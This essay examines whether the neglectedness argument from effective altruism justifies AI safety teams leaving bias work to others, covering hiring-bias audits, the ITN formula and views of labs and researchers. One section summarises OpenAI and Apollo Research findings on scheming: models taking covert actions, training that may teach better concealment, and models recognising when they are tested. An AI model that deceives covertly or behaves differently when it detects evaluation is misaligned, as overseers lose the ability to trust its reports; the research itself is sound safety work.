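# Neglectedness as a reason to leave bias work out of AI safety teams

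## The argument and the two kinds of work it separates

Frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ safety teams to keep advanced AI under human control and to stop people from using it to cause mass casualties. Their models can also treat people unfairly because of their race, sex or other group membership, and researchers disagree about whether safety teams should work on that problem too. One argument for leaving it to others is based on neglectedness, meaning how few people work on a problem or how little money it receives. The argument is that unfairness in AI already had plenty of researchers while catastrophe had few, so a safety researcher does more good by working on catastrophe.

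The reasoning comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct careers and money to where they do the most good per unit of effort.

### Testing for bias

Bias work means finding, measuring and reducing unfair treatment of groups by AI systems. Such treatment is one of several present harms, meaning harms that deployed systems already cause. Others include privacy loss and harm to vulnerable users.

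A typical task is to check whether a model judges the same job application differently under a different name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this check on fourteen language models. They built pairs of candidates with identical education, work history, age and gender, then gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time with a real US job posting, and asked whether to offer a phone screen, yes or no. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. At that rate, an employer who used the model to screen 100,000 Black-named applicants and 100,000 otherwise identical White-named ones would call back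 about 2,100 fewer of the Black-named applicants.

Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

Other audits have produced different results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to suggest salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The male version received a higher average salary in every combination of model and recruiter role, by roughly 1 to 3 percent. But the versions also differed in their adjectives, with words like "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of name, title and pronouns, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study by Vohra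 and Ravikiran that changed only the name in hiring, lending and medical applications. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic cues did. So a good part of bias work is deciding which tests to trust, and a single audit that finds no bias does not complete that work.

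### Testing for hidden aims

Catastrophic-risk work is meant to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend.

A typical task here is testing for scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. OpenAI compares this to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers the tracks, and who therefore looks from outside as lawful as an honest trader and better at the job. Together with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for this kind of behaviour, OpenAI built situations in which a model could gain by hiding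 something. The researchers couldn't observe a model's secret aims directly, so they counted covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. OpenAI's o3 model did so in 13% of cases. After the researchers trained it to read and reason about written rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4%.

That may be success, but this kind of training can also teach a model to hide better, and the two outcomes look the same from outside. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which by itself lowers the rate. On a separate set of conversations meant to resemble ordinary use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly start seriously harmful scheming, and described the work as preparation for later systems. Testing has continued,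 and in July 2026 Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison.

The two tasks involve similar laboratory work. In both, researchers design controlled situations, run a model through them thousands of times and argue about what the counts mean. A person who can do one could probably learn to do the other, so it makes sense to say the tasks compete for the same staff.

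The words "alignment" and "safety" don't settle which of the two kinds of work a safety team should do, so a case for leaving bias out has to rest on something else. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines alignment broadly, as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. Under that definition, a model that marks down job applicants because of their names, against its maker's wishes, is misaligned. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that discriminatory police software is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

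### Two communities and a careers adviser

People who work on AI safety and people who work on bias mostly trained in different fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such worries into laboratory problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured objective without doing what its designers wanted. Research on bias grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Safety researchers tend to look for the fault in a badly specified objective, while bias researchers tend to look for it in the unequal institutions that produced the data and that use the software.

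Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. But about half of the authors with two or more papers fell into a mixed category, which is some reason for caution about the split. Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two camps a caricature. It does leave out many people, but it still describes fairly well who trained with whom.

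Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism nonprofit that gives career advice, in 2011. At first it strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. From around 2015, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, it favoured direct work on problems instead. It chooses among problems by their importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how much progress extra work would make) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them), a test known as ITN.

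80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the test changed its founders' priorities. They began with global poverty, because the poorest people abroad are far worse off than poor people in rich countries and receive far less help. They moved on to factory farming, then to future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything, and then to existential risks, which could permanently end civilisation. In 2016 they ranked AI first. At each step, the next problem seemed larger and seemed to have fewer people working on it. The advice changed some careers. Neel Nanda, an undergraduate mathematician who had expected to go into finance or further study, met safety researchers through 80,000 Hours and now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models.

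In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put nearly all its new effort into artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at almost any cognitive task. It conceded that the non-AI areas it was giving up would become "more neglected" as a result. This matters for any argument from neglect, because the number of people working on a problem changes when people act on advice based on that number.

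### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for leaving bias work out of safety teams has five premises.

1. Safety staff are scarce.
2. One more worker does more good where fewer people already work.
3. Bias has more workers than catastrophic risk.
4. The stakes of catastrophic risk are at least as large as those of bias.
5. Other people will do the bias work.

Therefore, safety teams should leave bias work out.

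Hiring records and budgets are relevant to the first premise, but they support it only if they show that a lab has to choose between bias work and alignment work. A lab may be very short of alignment researchers and still be able to recruit fairness specialists who would never have joined an alignment team. In that case, the bias work takes no one away from alignment.

The second premise is the claim from economic theory that marginal value (the good done by one more worker) falls as a field fills up. This holds only if other things are equal, including tractability, the third part of the ITN test. The five premises cover only importance and neglectedness. If an extra year of bias work reliably yields a fairer model while an extra year of work on scheming yields a result nobody can interpret, the crowded field could still be the better place to go. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* asserts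 that work on its problem is tractable as well as neglected, but the organisation acknowledges in its own guide that progress on AI risk is much harder to recognise than progress on global health. The hiring audits show a gap that changed sign within about a year of model releases, which at least suggests that developers can move it, though it overshot in several models.

Counting bears on the third premise, and the answer depends on the year and on who counts as working on what.

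The fourth premise can't be settled by experiment because it depends on a forecast and a moral view. 80,000 Hours reasons that cutting the chance of an event that could kill everyone by 1% is worth about 80 million lives, which is 1% of the people now alive, without counting future generations. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of over 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The hard part is estimating how much of that 1% a single researcher could account for, which the survey doesn't address. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement between the communities is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. They also describe a difference in values. One side mostly wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, while the other gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone who rejects the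 fourth premise might be rejecting the probability or the moral weighting, and evidence about one won't persuade someone who objects to the other.

The fifth premise is a prediction about what other people will do. Checking it requires finding out which specific people have the job, whether they can examine the model before release, and whether they have the authority to change it. The third premise doesn't establish the fifth, because thousands of people around the world may study bias without any of them being able to retrain a particular company's model.

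The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that a team should always send its staff where they do the most good. Without it, premises about where a worker does the most good don't support a conclusion about what a team ought to do. Many people would reject that assumption for a company whose own product is doing the harm.

### Team, firm and field

"Leave bias work out" can mean three different things, and the premises support them to very different degrees.

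Leaving bias out of a safety team's work can mean dividing labour within a company, so that other teams handle bias. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new group to work on aligning AI more capable than people, which it dissolved the following year. The announcement described the group's work as "in addition to existing work" at the company on other risks, including bias and discrimination.

It can mean leaving bias out of the firm, so that no employee anywhere in the company has the job.

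Or it can mean leaving bias out of the field's priorities, so that funders, career advisers and the people who write major assessments rank it low or pass over it. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example. Its 2025 edition covered bias, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and aims to complement assessments of fairness and human rights by other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. This choice limited the scope of one document and, somewhat as in the fifth premise, relied on others to cover the rest, without any finding that bias matters less.

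An example shows why the level matters. Suppose a lab has forty people on its safety team and five in a separate fairness group, and an employer wants to use the lab's next model to sort job applications. The safety team declines to run the test with matched CVs. The fairness group runs it before release and finds a gap of two percentage points. It reports the gap to the engineers who train the model, and they correct it, so the safety team's refusal leaves no applicant worse off.

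Suppose the lab's managers hear the same argument and also close the fairness group, because many people at universities already study bias. The closure barely changes the number of bias researchers in the world, and those at universities can still test the model once it is on sale, much as Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models through commercial interfaces. But by then the employer has started sorting applications with it. Academics who find the gap can publish it and write to the company, though nobody there now has the job of reading such reports.

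## How neglectedness is meant to raise the value of one more worker

The case for leaving bias work to others assumes that one more worker does more good where fewer people already work. That assumption comes from the ITN test, which Holden Karnofsky developed as a loose checklist around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the test a mathematical form in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours then used that form.

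### The formula

Someone choosing where to work wants to know the good done per extra worker. Cotton-Barratt's version splits that quantity into three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra worker

When we multiply the three factors, "percentage of the problem solved" cancels because it is on the bottom in importance and on the top in tractability. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness, which leaves good done per extra worker.

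In an invented example, solving 1% of a problem does 500 units of good, and a 1% increase in staff solves 0.02% of the problem. The field has 200 workers, so one more person is a 0.5% increase and adds 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5 units of good.

Neglectedness in this formula is the inverse of the headcount, since one newcomer enlarges a field of R workers by 100/R percent. Tractability is harder to quantify. 80,000 Hours used to score it by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes the switch to estimating the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. That share might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a slow one.

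### Logarithmic returns

The formula is true by definition, so it can't favour small fields on its own. If a 1% increase in staff achieved a tenth as much in a field one tenth the size, one more worker would achieve the same in either field. Preferring the smaller field also requires the empirical claim that a given percentage increase in staff achieves about as much in a small field as in a large one, which economists would call logarithmic returns.

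The usual argument is that one more worker achieves more in a neglected field because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Governments and large foundations have since paid for most of that vaccination, and the cheapest life-saving programmes left for donors cost around $3,000 per life.

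In symbols, let R be the number of workers in a field and V the total good they do, and suppose that

V = W ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm and W is a constant for that field. Doubling the workforce adds W ln 2R − W ln R = W ln 2, or about 0.69W, whatever R was to begin with. Adding one worker yields W ln(R + 1) − W ln R, which for any sizeable field is very close to W/R. So the marginal value of a worker falls in proportion to the number already there.

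In the ITN test, neglectedness is the factor 1/R, and the constant W combines importance and tractability. If solving the whole problem would do S units of good (importance), and each doubling of R solves a share t of it (tractability), then W = St/ln 2.

In the discussion under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Kwa (2022) builds on earlier work by Cotton-Barratt to offer one model of why returns would be logarithmic rather than follow some other flattening curve. If solving a problem takes some threshold of effort, and nobody knows even roughly how high that threshold is, then each doubling of effort is about as likely as any other to cross it. Going from 300 workers to 600 has about the same chance of success as going from 3,000 to 6,000, but it takes 300 new people instead of 3,000.

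That is an argument from ignorance, and 80,000 Hours makes it cautiously. It considers a logarithm the most plausible shape but allows that returns could diminish faster or slightly slower. With a logarithm, a field one tenth the size offers a 10-fold advantage. The advantage would be about 3-fold if marginal value fell with the square root of R, and 100-fold if it fell with the square of R.

Estimating neglectedness also requires deciding which workers to count. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria nets wear out after two years, so only the last two years of spending on them is relevant, while for a malaria vaccine all past research spending is relevant. Bias work includes both work that lasts and work that has to be repeated. A method for measuring discrimination lasts, but an audit of one model provides little information about its successor, so audits have to be repeated. Counting everyone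 who has ever published on bias therefore makes auditing look more crowded than it is.

### 3,000 workers against 300

As an example with invented figures, suppose two fields have the same stakes and respond equally well to a doubling of effort, so that W is 3,000 units of good in each. One has 3,000 workers and the other has 300. One more worker adds 3,000/3,000 = 1 unit in the larger field and 3,000/300 = 10 units in the smaller.

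The larger field still does more good in total, about 24,000 units against 17,100. The rule compares only how much good the next person would add in each field. The smaller field's advantage shrinks as people join it. After 300 newcomers, the next one adds 5 units there instead of 10.

Now let the stakes or the tractability differ.

| Invented case | One more worker in the larger field (3,000) | One more worker in the smaller field (300) |
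|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes and tractability | 1 | 10 |
| Stakes 20 times as high in the larger field | 20 | 10 |
| A doubling solves a twentieth as much in the smaller field | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stakes 100 times as high in the smaller field, but a doubling solves a fiftieth as much | 1 | 20 |

A tenfold difference in headcount counts exactly as much as a tenfold difference in stakes or in tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, and then adds the scores. Its staff have reasonable confidence in a ranking when the totals differ by four points or more, and they treat a gap of three or less as a close call. The difference between 300 and 3,000 workers is two points, so with everything else equal, the organisation that popularised the test would call this comparison close.

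People who rank AI catastrophe far ahead of bias usually rely on its higher stakes to account for the part of the gap that neglectedness doesn't explain. They may well be right, but then their argument is mainly about importance and only secondarily about how many people work on each problem.

### Set-up costs and small teams

The first worker on a problem often doesn't do the most good, even though W/R is largest when R is smallest. *A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020) draws on animal welfare problems that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Šimčikas first saw their neglect as purely an advantage. But a newcomer to such a problem has no earlier research to build on, no experienced colleagues and no donors who have heard of it, while someone who joins an established suicide hotline has all three.

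The formula fails when nobody is working on a problem, because adding one person is then an infinite percentage increase. According to the EA Forum entry, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", meaning how existing work on a problem affects the value of additional work. Leverage can be applied whether returns are falling, constant or rising.

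A comment on Kwa's post gives an example of rising returns. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could pay for that distribution. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as an "ignorance prior", a starting assumption to give up once we know how a particular problem is structured.

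Defenders of the rule accept much of this. Šimčikas calls set-up costs a minor consideration, which the value of learning about a new problem can outweigh. Another reply is to compare whole investments instead of single workers. If a problem needs five people before it makes any progress, the comparison should be between what five people would achieve there and what five would achieve elsewhere. 80,000 Hours holds that diminishing returns are the norm for broad problem areas and that increasing returns are more likely inside organisations.

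That last concession seems to me to matter more than its authors intended, because a safety team is part of an organisation.

A lone fairness specialist at a lab has to build the tests, get access to unreleased models and persuade the engineers who train those models to act on the results. A team of four might manage all of this even if one person could manage none of it. In that case the fourth hire is worth more than the first, the reverse of what W/R implies.

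### Neglect as a warning sign

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Teleportation, for example, is neglected for good reason. *Neglectedness is not enough* makes the condition more precise by requiring the cause of the neglect to be independent of how much the problem matters and how solvable it is. Ageing at least partly fails this condition. It accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and only a few institutes try to prevent it directly, but one reason so few do is that many scientists think the problem is very hard.

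Anyone who uses neglect as a reason to work on AI catastrophe needs to explain why so few people have worked on it. 80,000 Hours says people undervalue future generations and reason badly about unlikely or unfamiliar disasters, which would be bad reasons for neglecting the problem. A commenter on Kwa's 2022 post gave a less flattering explanation, citing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, as seeing no promising way to tackle the core problem. Both explanations could be partly true, in which case the low headcount is weaker evidence for the value of one more worker than it looks.

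Kwa gives the best reply to this worry, arguing that tractability varies less than people suppose. If doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that hard, and that even a Mars colony would have better odds with a thousandfold increase. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and important problems that easy rarely stay unsolved. So most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. Kwa makes exceptions for problems that may be impossible, problems nobody knows how to begin, and problems where returns are far from logarithmic, such as clearing a pile of rubbish, where each extra hour removes about as much as the last.

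This limits how far difficulty can offset a millionfold difference in scale, but difficulty can still outweigh a tenfold difference in headcount. Suppose a doubling solves 2% of the smaller field's problem and 40% of the larger field's. Both figures are within Kwa's range of 1% to 100%, and the larger field is the better choice by a factor of two.

### Headcounts and stakes

A field can be large and still neglected. According to figures in 80,000 Hours' career guide, all countries together spend just under $200 billion a year on overseas aid. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, so this is at most $250 per person. The United States alone spends $1.7 trillion on welfare and has about 40 million people in relative poverty, which is $42,500 per person. Some of both sums goes to other people, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

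The marginal value W/R depends on the size of the problem relative to the work already going into it, so "thousands of people already work on bias" isn't an argument without an estimate of how much bias there is to fix. The claim that AI safety is no longer neglected because its staff has grown so much needs the same kind of estimate.

The ratio is also meaningful only if both halves describe the same problem. An easy mistake is to take the stakes of AI catastrophe as a whole but count only the people whose job titles mention alignment. Suppose that, besides the 300 workers in the smaller field, 1,200 engineers do security and reliability work that reduces the same risk just as effectively. The true R is then 1,500, and one more worker adds 2 units instead of 10, which removes most of the smaller field's advantage. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only people who work on a problem directly,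 and to lower the tractability estimate where others have already made much of the progress. This should give roughly the same answer if done consistently. Leaving out the 1,200 engineers without lowering tractability overstates the value of one more worker fivefold.

### Neglected solutions inside crowded problems

People join particular projects, and a crowded problem can contain projects that hardly anyone works on. Linsefors and Ace (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, use nuclear war as an example. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing it, but very little of that goes to finding foods that could grow without sunlight in a nuclear winter. Linsefors and Ace propose measuring how neglected solutions are, rather than problems.

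In the invented example, suppose 15 of the 3,000 workers in the larger field test and correct frontier models before release, and this task accounts for a tenth of the field's W. One more person on the task adds 300/15 = 20 units, twice as much as in the smaller field. This difference can't be seen from the larger field's average crowding.

The replies to Linsefors and Ace are reasonable. One commenter warns that when a well-staffed field has passed over a solution, someone may have already examined and rejected it. Another disputes one of their examples, rainforest protection, arguing that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. A third thinks specific solutions are too narrow to plan a career around, because the best ones change within a few years while the broad problem remains.

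80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redrawing its boundaries, and anyone can define a niche so narrowly that nobody works in it. Advocates of catastrophic-risk work can do this too. A fair comparison is between the best available projects in each field, which requires knowing something about those projects.

Dickens (2016) concludes in *Evaluation Frameworks* that importance, tractability and neglectedness are stand-ins for marginal impact. They are useful for a first look at a problem, but people should drop them once they know enough to estimate the impact of a specific project. *Against neglectedness* goes further and gives neglectedness much less weight as evidence than even a shallow look at the cause itself. The defence of using the three factors is that people sometimes can't estimate impact directly. Most people would struggle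 to guess how much one more researcher contributes to preventing an AI catastrophe, and may do better by separately guessing the stakes, the headcount and the effect of doubling it. This defence is weaker for a hiring audit, where the cost is known and the result is a number.

### Counting one fact twice

People who use the ITN test informally can count the same observation three times. If few people work on a problem, they may conclude that it is neglected, that it is important because most of it remains unsolved, and that it is tractable because the easy discoveries haven't been made yet. An adviser who gives the smaller field a tenfold advantage for neglect and another tenfold advantage for its easy discoveries gets a hundredfold advantage, when the example supports only a tenfold one.

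Loose definitions make it easy to count a field's headcount twice. The blog post *Effective Altruism* defines neglectedness as how much good an additional person would do, which is the result of the whole formula rather than one of its factors. Judging stakes and tractability as if both fields had the same number of workers, then bringing in headcount once, avoids the mistake. The 80,000 Hours definition of tractability does this fairly well because it measures the effect of doubling the effort in each field, whatever the field's size.

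### From one worker to a whole team

The formula treats workers as interchangeable, although some suit a field much better than others. 80,000 Hours adds up to four points for personal fit, which on its scale is a factor of 100 between someone badly suited to a field and someone exceptionally suited to it. Even if that factor is too large, a gifted fairness researcher who would make a mediocre alignment researcher could easily lose more by switching than the tenfold advantage would add.

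80,000 Hours also advises large groups to spread their members over several problems, because the first people to move use up the best openings. This advice gives limited support to the case for bias work. If a safety team of forty moved from the larger field to the smaller one, the next worker would still add 8.8 units in the smaller field and about 1 in the larger. Forty people are too few to change which field gains more from another worker, so a team that accepted the example's assumptions would have no reason to divide its members between the fields. It would have a reason if some members were much better suited to bias work, or if a few could fill a niche such as testing unreleased models.

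The rule can only rank options for the next worker, and only if returns are roughly logarithmic and we have separate estimates of the stakes and tractability. A low rank doesn't make the work worthless, since the 3,001st worker in the larger field still adds 1 unit of good.

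## The reasons labs, researchers and advisers gave

People who leave bias work to others have given four reasons. The neglectedness argument is that plenty of people already work on bias. The other three reasons are that an AI catastrophe would be far worse, that researchers have to specialise, and that bias is so politically divisive that AI safety would lose its support by including it. The neglectedness argument comes mainly from effective altruists deciding where to put their own time and money. Labs and governments have usually given one of the other reasons.

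### Effective altruists and their own priorities

In a comment on the EA Forum, Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who has written about AI safety funding, called work on unemployment, bias, fairness and misinformation "highly valuable" but expected these problems to be less neglected than existential risk because they are more visible and closer in time. McAleese also wrote that the possibility of existential catastrophe greatly outweighs AI's other effects, but acknowledged that this view depended partly on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the long-term future.

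McAleese inferred the neglect from visibility, without counting people, which is reasonable as a first guess. The conclusion was also modest, since McAleese was explaining why a post focused on effective altruist funders and said less about universities, and offered no advice to labs.

The same comment recommends an essay by Gavin Leech, who argues that universities contribute a good deal to AI safety, even if their work is given much less weight, because academics study transparency, robustness and bias. If Leech is right, some bias researchers should also be counted as safety researchers. In the invented example of 3,000 people working on bias and 300 on safety, counting 500 of the bias researchers in both groups would cut the ratio from ten to less than four.

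In another comment, McAleese was "pretty sure" that OpenAI had far more people working on near-term problems than on long-term risks, even after its new alignment team had grown to about twenty. This applies the claim of neglect to a single firm rather than the whole field. It was only an impression, and near-term problems include much besides bias.

Another forum user asked whether anyone had produced even a rough estimate showing that AI bias was large and tractable enough to investigate further. This user had always considered bias a problem that someone should work on, but one that gets "plenty of coverage in the non-EA world" and doesn't seem compelling for a tiny community. As evidence of that coverage, the user cited attention from large technology and media companies. But media coverage doesn't correct a model, and a technology company's interest helps only if the company assigns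 staff to the work. The other person in the exchange agreed that effective altruists needn't be preoccupied with bias, and objected only to the much bolder claim that it isn't a problem at all.

Both were discussing the priorities of a small movement that sells no AI models. A lab that used their reasoning would have to say who else was working on bias in its own products.

Funders had called AI risk neglected years earlier. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky judged the cause "highly neglected in important respects". The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had put substantial work into mapping the relevant researchers, donors and institutions. Karnofsky compared the cause with AI research in general, a large and growing field in which most people weren't trying to reduce these risks. A donor could agree with him and still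 think bias work was short of people too.

80,000 Hours makes a similar comparison in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026). The article calls the risks from advanced AI severely neglected, but it compares them with conservation and public health rather than with work on present AI harms. In response to the objection that the real danger comes from current AI, Qureshi says that these dangers are "real and serious" and that lots of people should work on them, but that work on longer-term risks still needs to grow significantly. This is mainly because Qureshi expects future dangers to be much more severe than present ones.

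Qureshi also doubts that the choice is always hard. Research on getting models to do what people want, or on working out why a model acted as it did, would help to stop future systems from taking power and would probably also help to stop current ones from discriminating against marginalised groups. Qureshi concedes that not all work on future risks will help with both problems. Readers still have to choose because they have limited time in their careers, and Qureshi wants many of them, "though not all", to work on the worst cases.

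That advice is for individuals choosing their next career. It would be odd for a company to cite it as a reason to have nobody working on bias, since it includes the view that many people should work on it.

### What safety researchers wrote

Safety researchers describing their own work have tended to endorse research on fairness and then turn to something else. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but they focus on another class of problem, accidents. By this they mean unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a system the wrong objective or train it carelessly. They say that some kinds of accident had received little study because earlier systems were too simple to go wrong in those ways, but they don't argue that fairness had too many researchers.

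Their definition of an accident classifies problems by cause, regardless of who is harmed, so it still covers a good deal of bias. One of their five problems is distributional shift, in which a system is given data unlike the data it was trained on. Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google to OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, explained it with a case of racial bias in the interview that Conn published as *Transcript* (2016). Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei blamed training photographs that showed mostly white people, and said the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar and been cautious about labelling it.

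The definition, read literally, also covers a CV screener that learns from a company's past discrimination. Its designers wanted good hires but gave it the wrong objective, imitating old decisions.

In the same interview, Amodei defended specialisation. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, asked whether engineers ignore the social effects of their work because they think these are somebody else's job. Amodei had heard people say so and didn't much mind. He called research "a process of specialization" and said a person who only wants to build a better speech recogniser can leave the social questions to others, provided that enough people in the field take them up. He was talking about engineers who worked on neither safety nor fairness, but the reasoning applies equally to a safety researcher who leaves fairness to a colleague. Amodei said he was interested in fairness himself.

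He came close to the neglectedness argument when he applied the logic of diminishing returns to how safety researchers should choose topics. He thought that a year earlier too few researchers had been considering the effects of their work. He hoped that interesting results would draw more people in, and that some would go elsewhere if a topic became too crowded. Baum had seen researchers crowd into popular topics whether or not they were most needed there, and doubted that the process worked so smoothly.

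A year later, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei described a safety team of two, with a third member about to join, at a company of about 55 people. His interviewer worked for 80,000 Hours, so this would have been a natural occasion to say that bias already had enough people. He did say that "very few people" had been looking for general ways to make neural networks reliable, but he objected to treating short-term and long-term safety as separate topics that compete. He preferred to find a fault common to both and study it in present systems. For distributional shift, the short-term version was the photo label, and the long-term version was a highly capable AI that learns in a simulation and then breaks things in a real world that differs from it.

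Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues updated the 2016 list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They strongly support the "large ecosystem of work" on the social consequences of machine learning, including fairness, but they review only papers that set out paths to safe systems. They say this is "for purposes of scope", though a reader could take "large ecosystem" as a hint that fairness already has enough people.

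Earlier in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues say they look for dangers that will grow as models become more capable, or that will otherwise become harder to address within the decade, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. This rule doesn't consider how many people already work on a problem. Bias doesn't clearly fit it, since the racial gap that Gao and colleagues measured in hiring neither grew nor shrank steadily from older models to newer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also list fairness among the values that researchers should try to teach models, so they keep fairness as a goal of alignment even though they leave out fairness research as a field.

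In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) doubts that the two kinds of work compete. Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was answering people who made the opposite complaint, that worries about superintelligence distract from real problems such as algorithmic bias. Krakovna argued that donors who paid for research on advanced AI would probably not have paid for work that applied only to current systems, so they weren't taking money from bias work. Few researchers had left other work for the small field of advanced AI safety. People who cared most about social justice were drawn to bias, while those who cared most about the distant future were drawn to superintelligence. Krakovna saw some competition for media attention but was happy to concede nearly all of it to current problems, because most coverage of advanced AI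 had been alarmist and harmful.

If people sort themselves this way, safety researchers can leave bias to others without arguing that it is less neglected, since each field gets the people who want to work in it. The sorting also weakens the neglectedness argument, because telling people to move to a less crowded field achieves little if they don't want to go. But Krakovna was describing whole fields with separate donors, whereas teams within a lab share one budget and can compete for posts and computing time.

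OpenAI left bias work out of the new alignment team it announced in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be spread over four years. OpenAI justified this by the danger, which included human extinction, and by the lack of any known way to control an AI much smarter than people. Other staff continued to work on bias, and the company was also consulting experts from other disciplines on related social questions. Its reasons were therefore larger stakes and a division of labour. It called the alignment problem unsolved, which is a different claim from saying that fewer researchers worked on it than on bias.

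No lab leader or head of a safety team appears to have said publicly that a lab should skip bias work because enough people elsewhere were doing it. Companies rarely explain why they don't do certain work, so some may have thought this or said it in private.

Karen Hao, who reported on OpenAI from the inside for the book *Empire of AI*, describes different motives in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. Hao found near-religious movements around the beliefs that artificial general intelligence could solve all of humanity's problems or could kill everyone, and couldn't tell whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared such beliefs or merely found them useful. Hao also describes a commercial motive for some work on present harms: OpenAI hired contractors in Kenya to help build a filter because a product that produced racist abuse would have caused a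 public relations crisis. Hao objects that a remote and unscientific possibility shouldn't excuse damage happening now. This objection disputes the claim about stakes, so it would be just as strong if bias researchers were outnumbered.

### The dispute over the word "safety"

Some people want to keep bias separate from catastrophic risk because they fear the association would harm the rest of AI safety. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported on a meeting of a committee that advises the White House on AI, where a panel discussed what "AI safety" should cover. One attendee worried that a broad definition would group political subjects, such as content moderation, with nonpolitical ones, such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then see all of AI safety as "woke AI". In 2022, Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, voiced a related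 fear that companies' use of alignment methods to make chatbots inoffensive would turn people against alignment itself.

Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and advocates of AI safety worried that such incidents discredited their whole movement.

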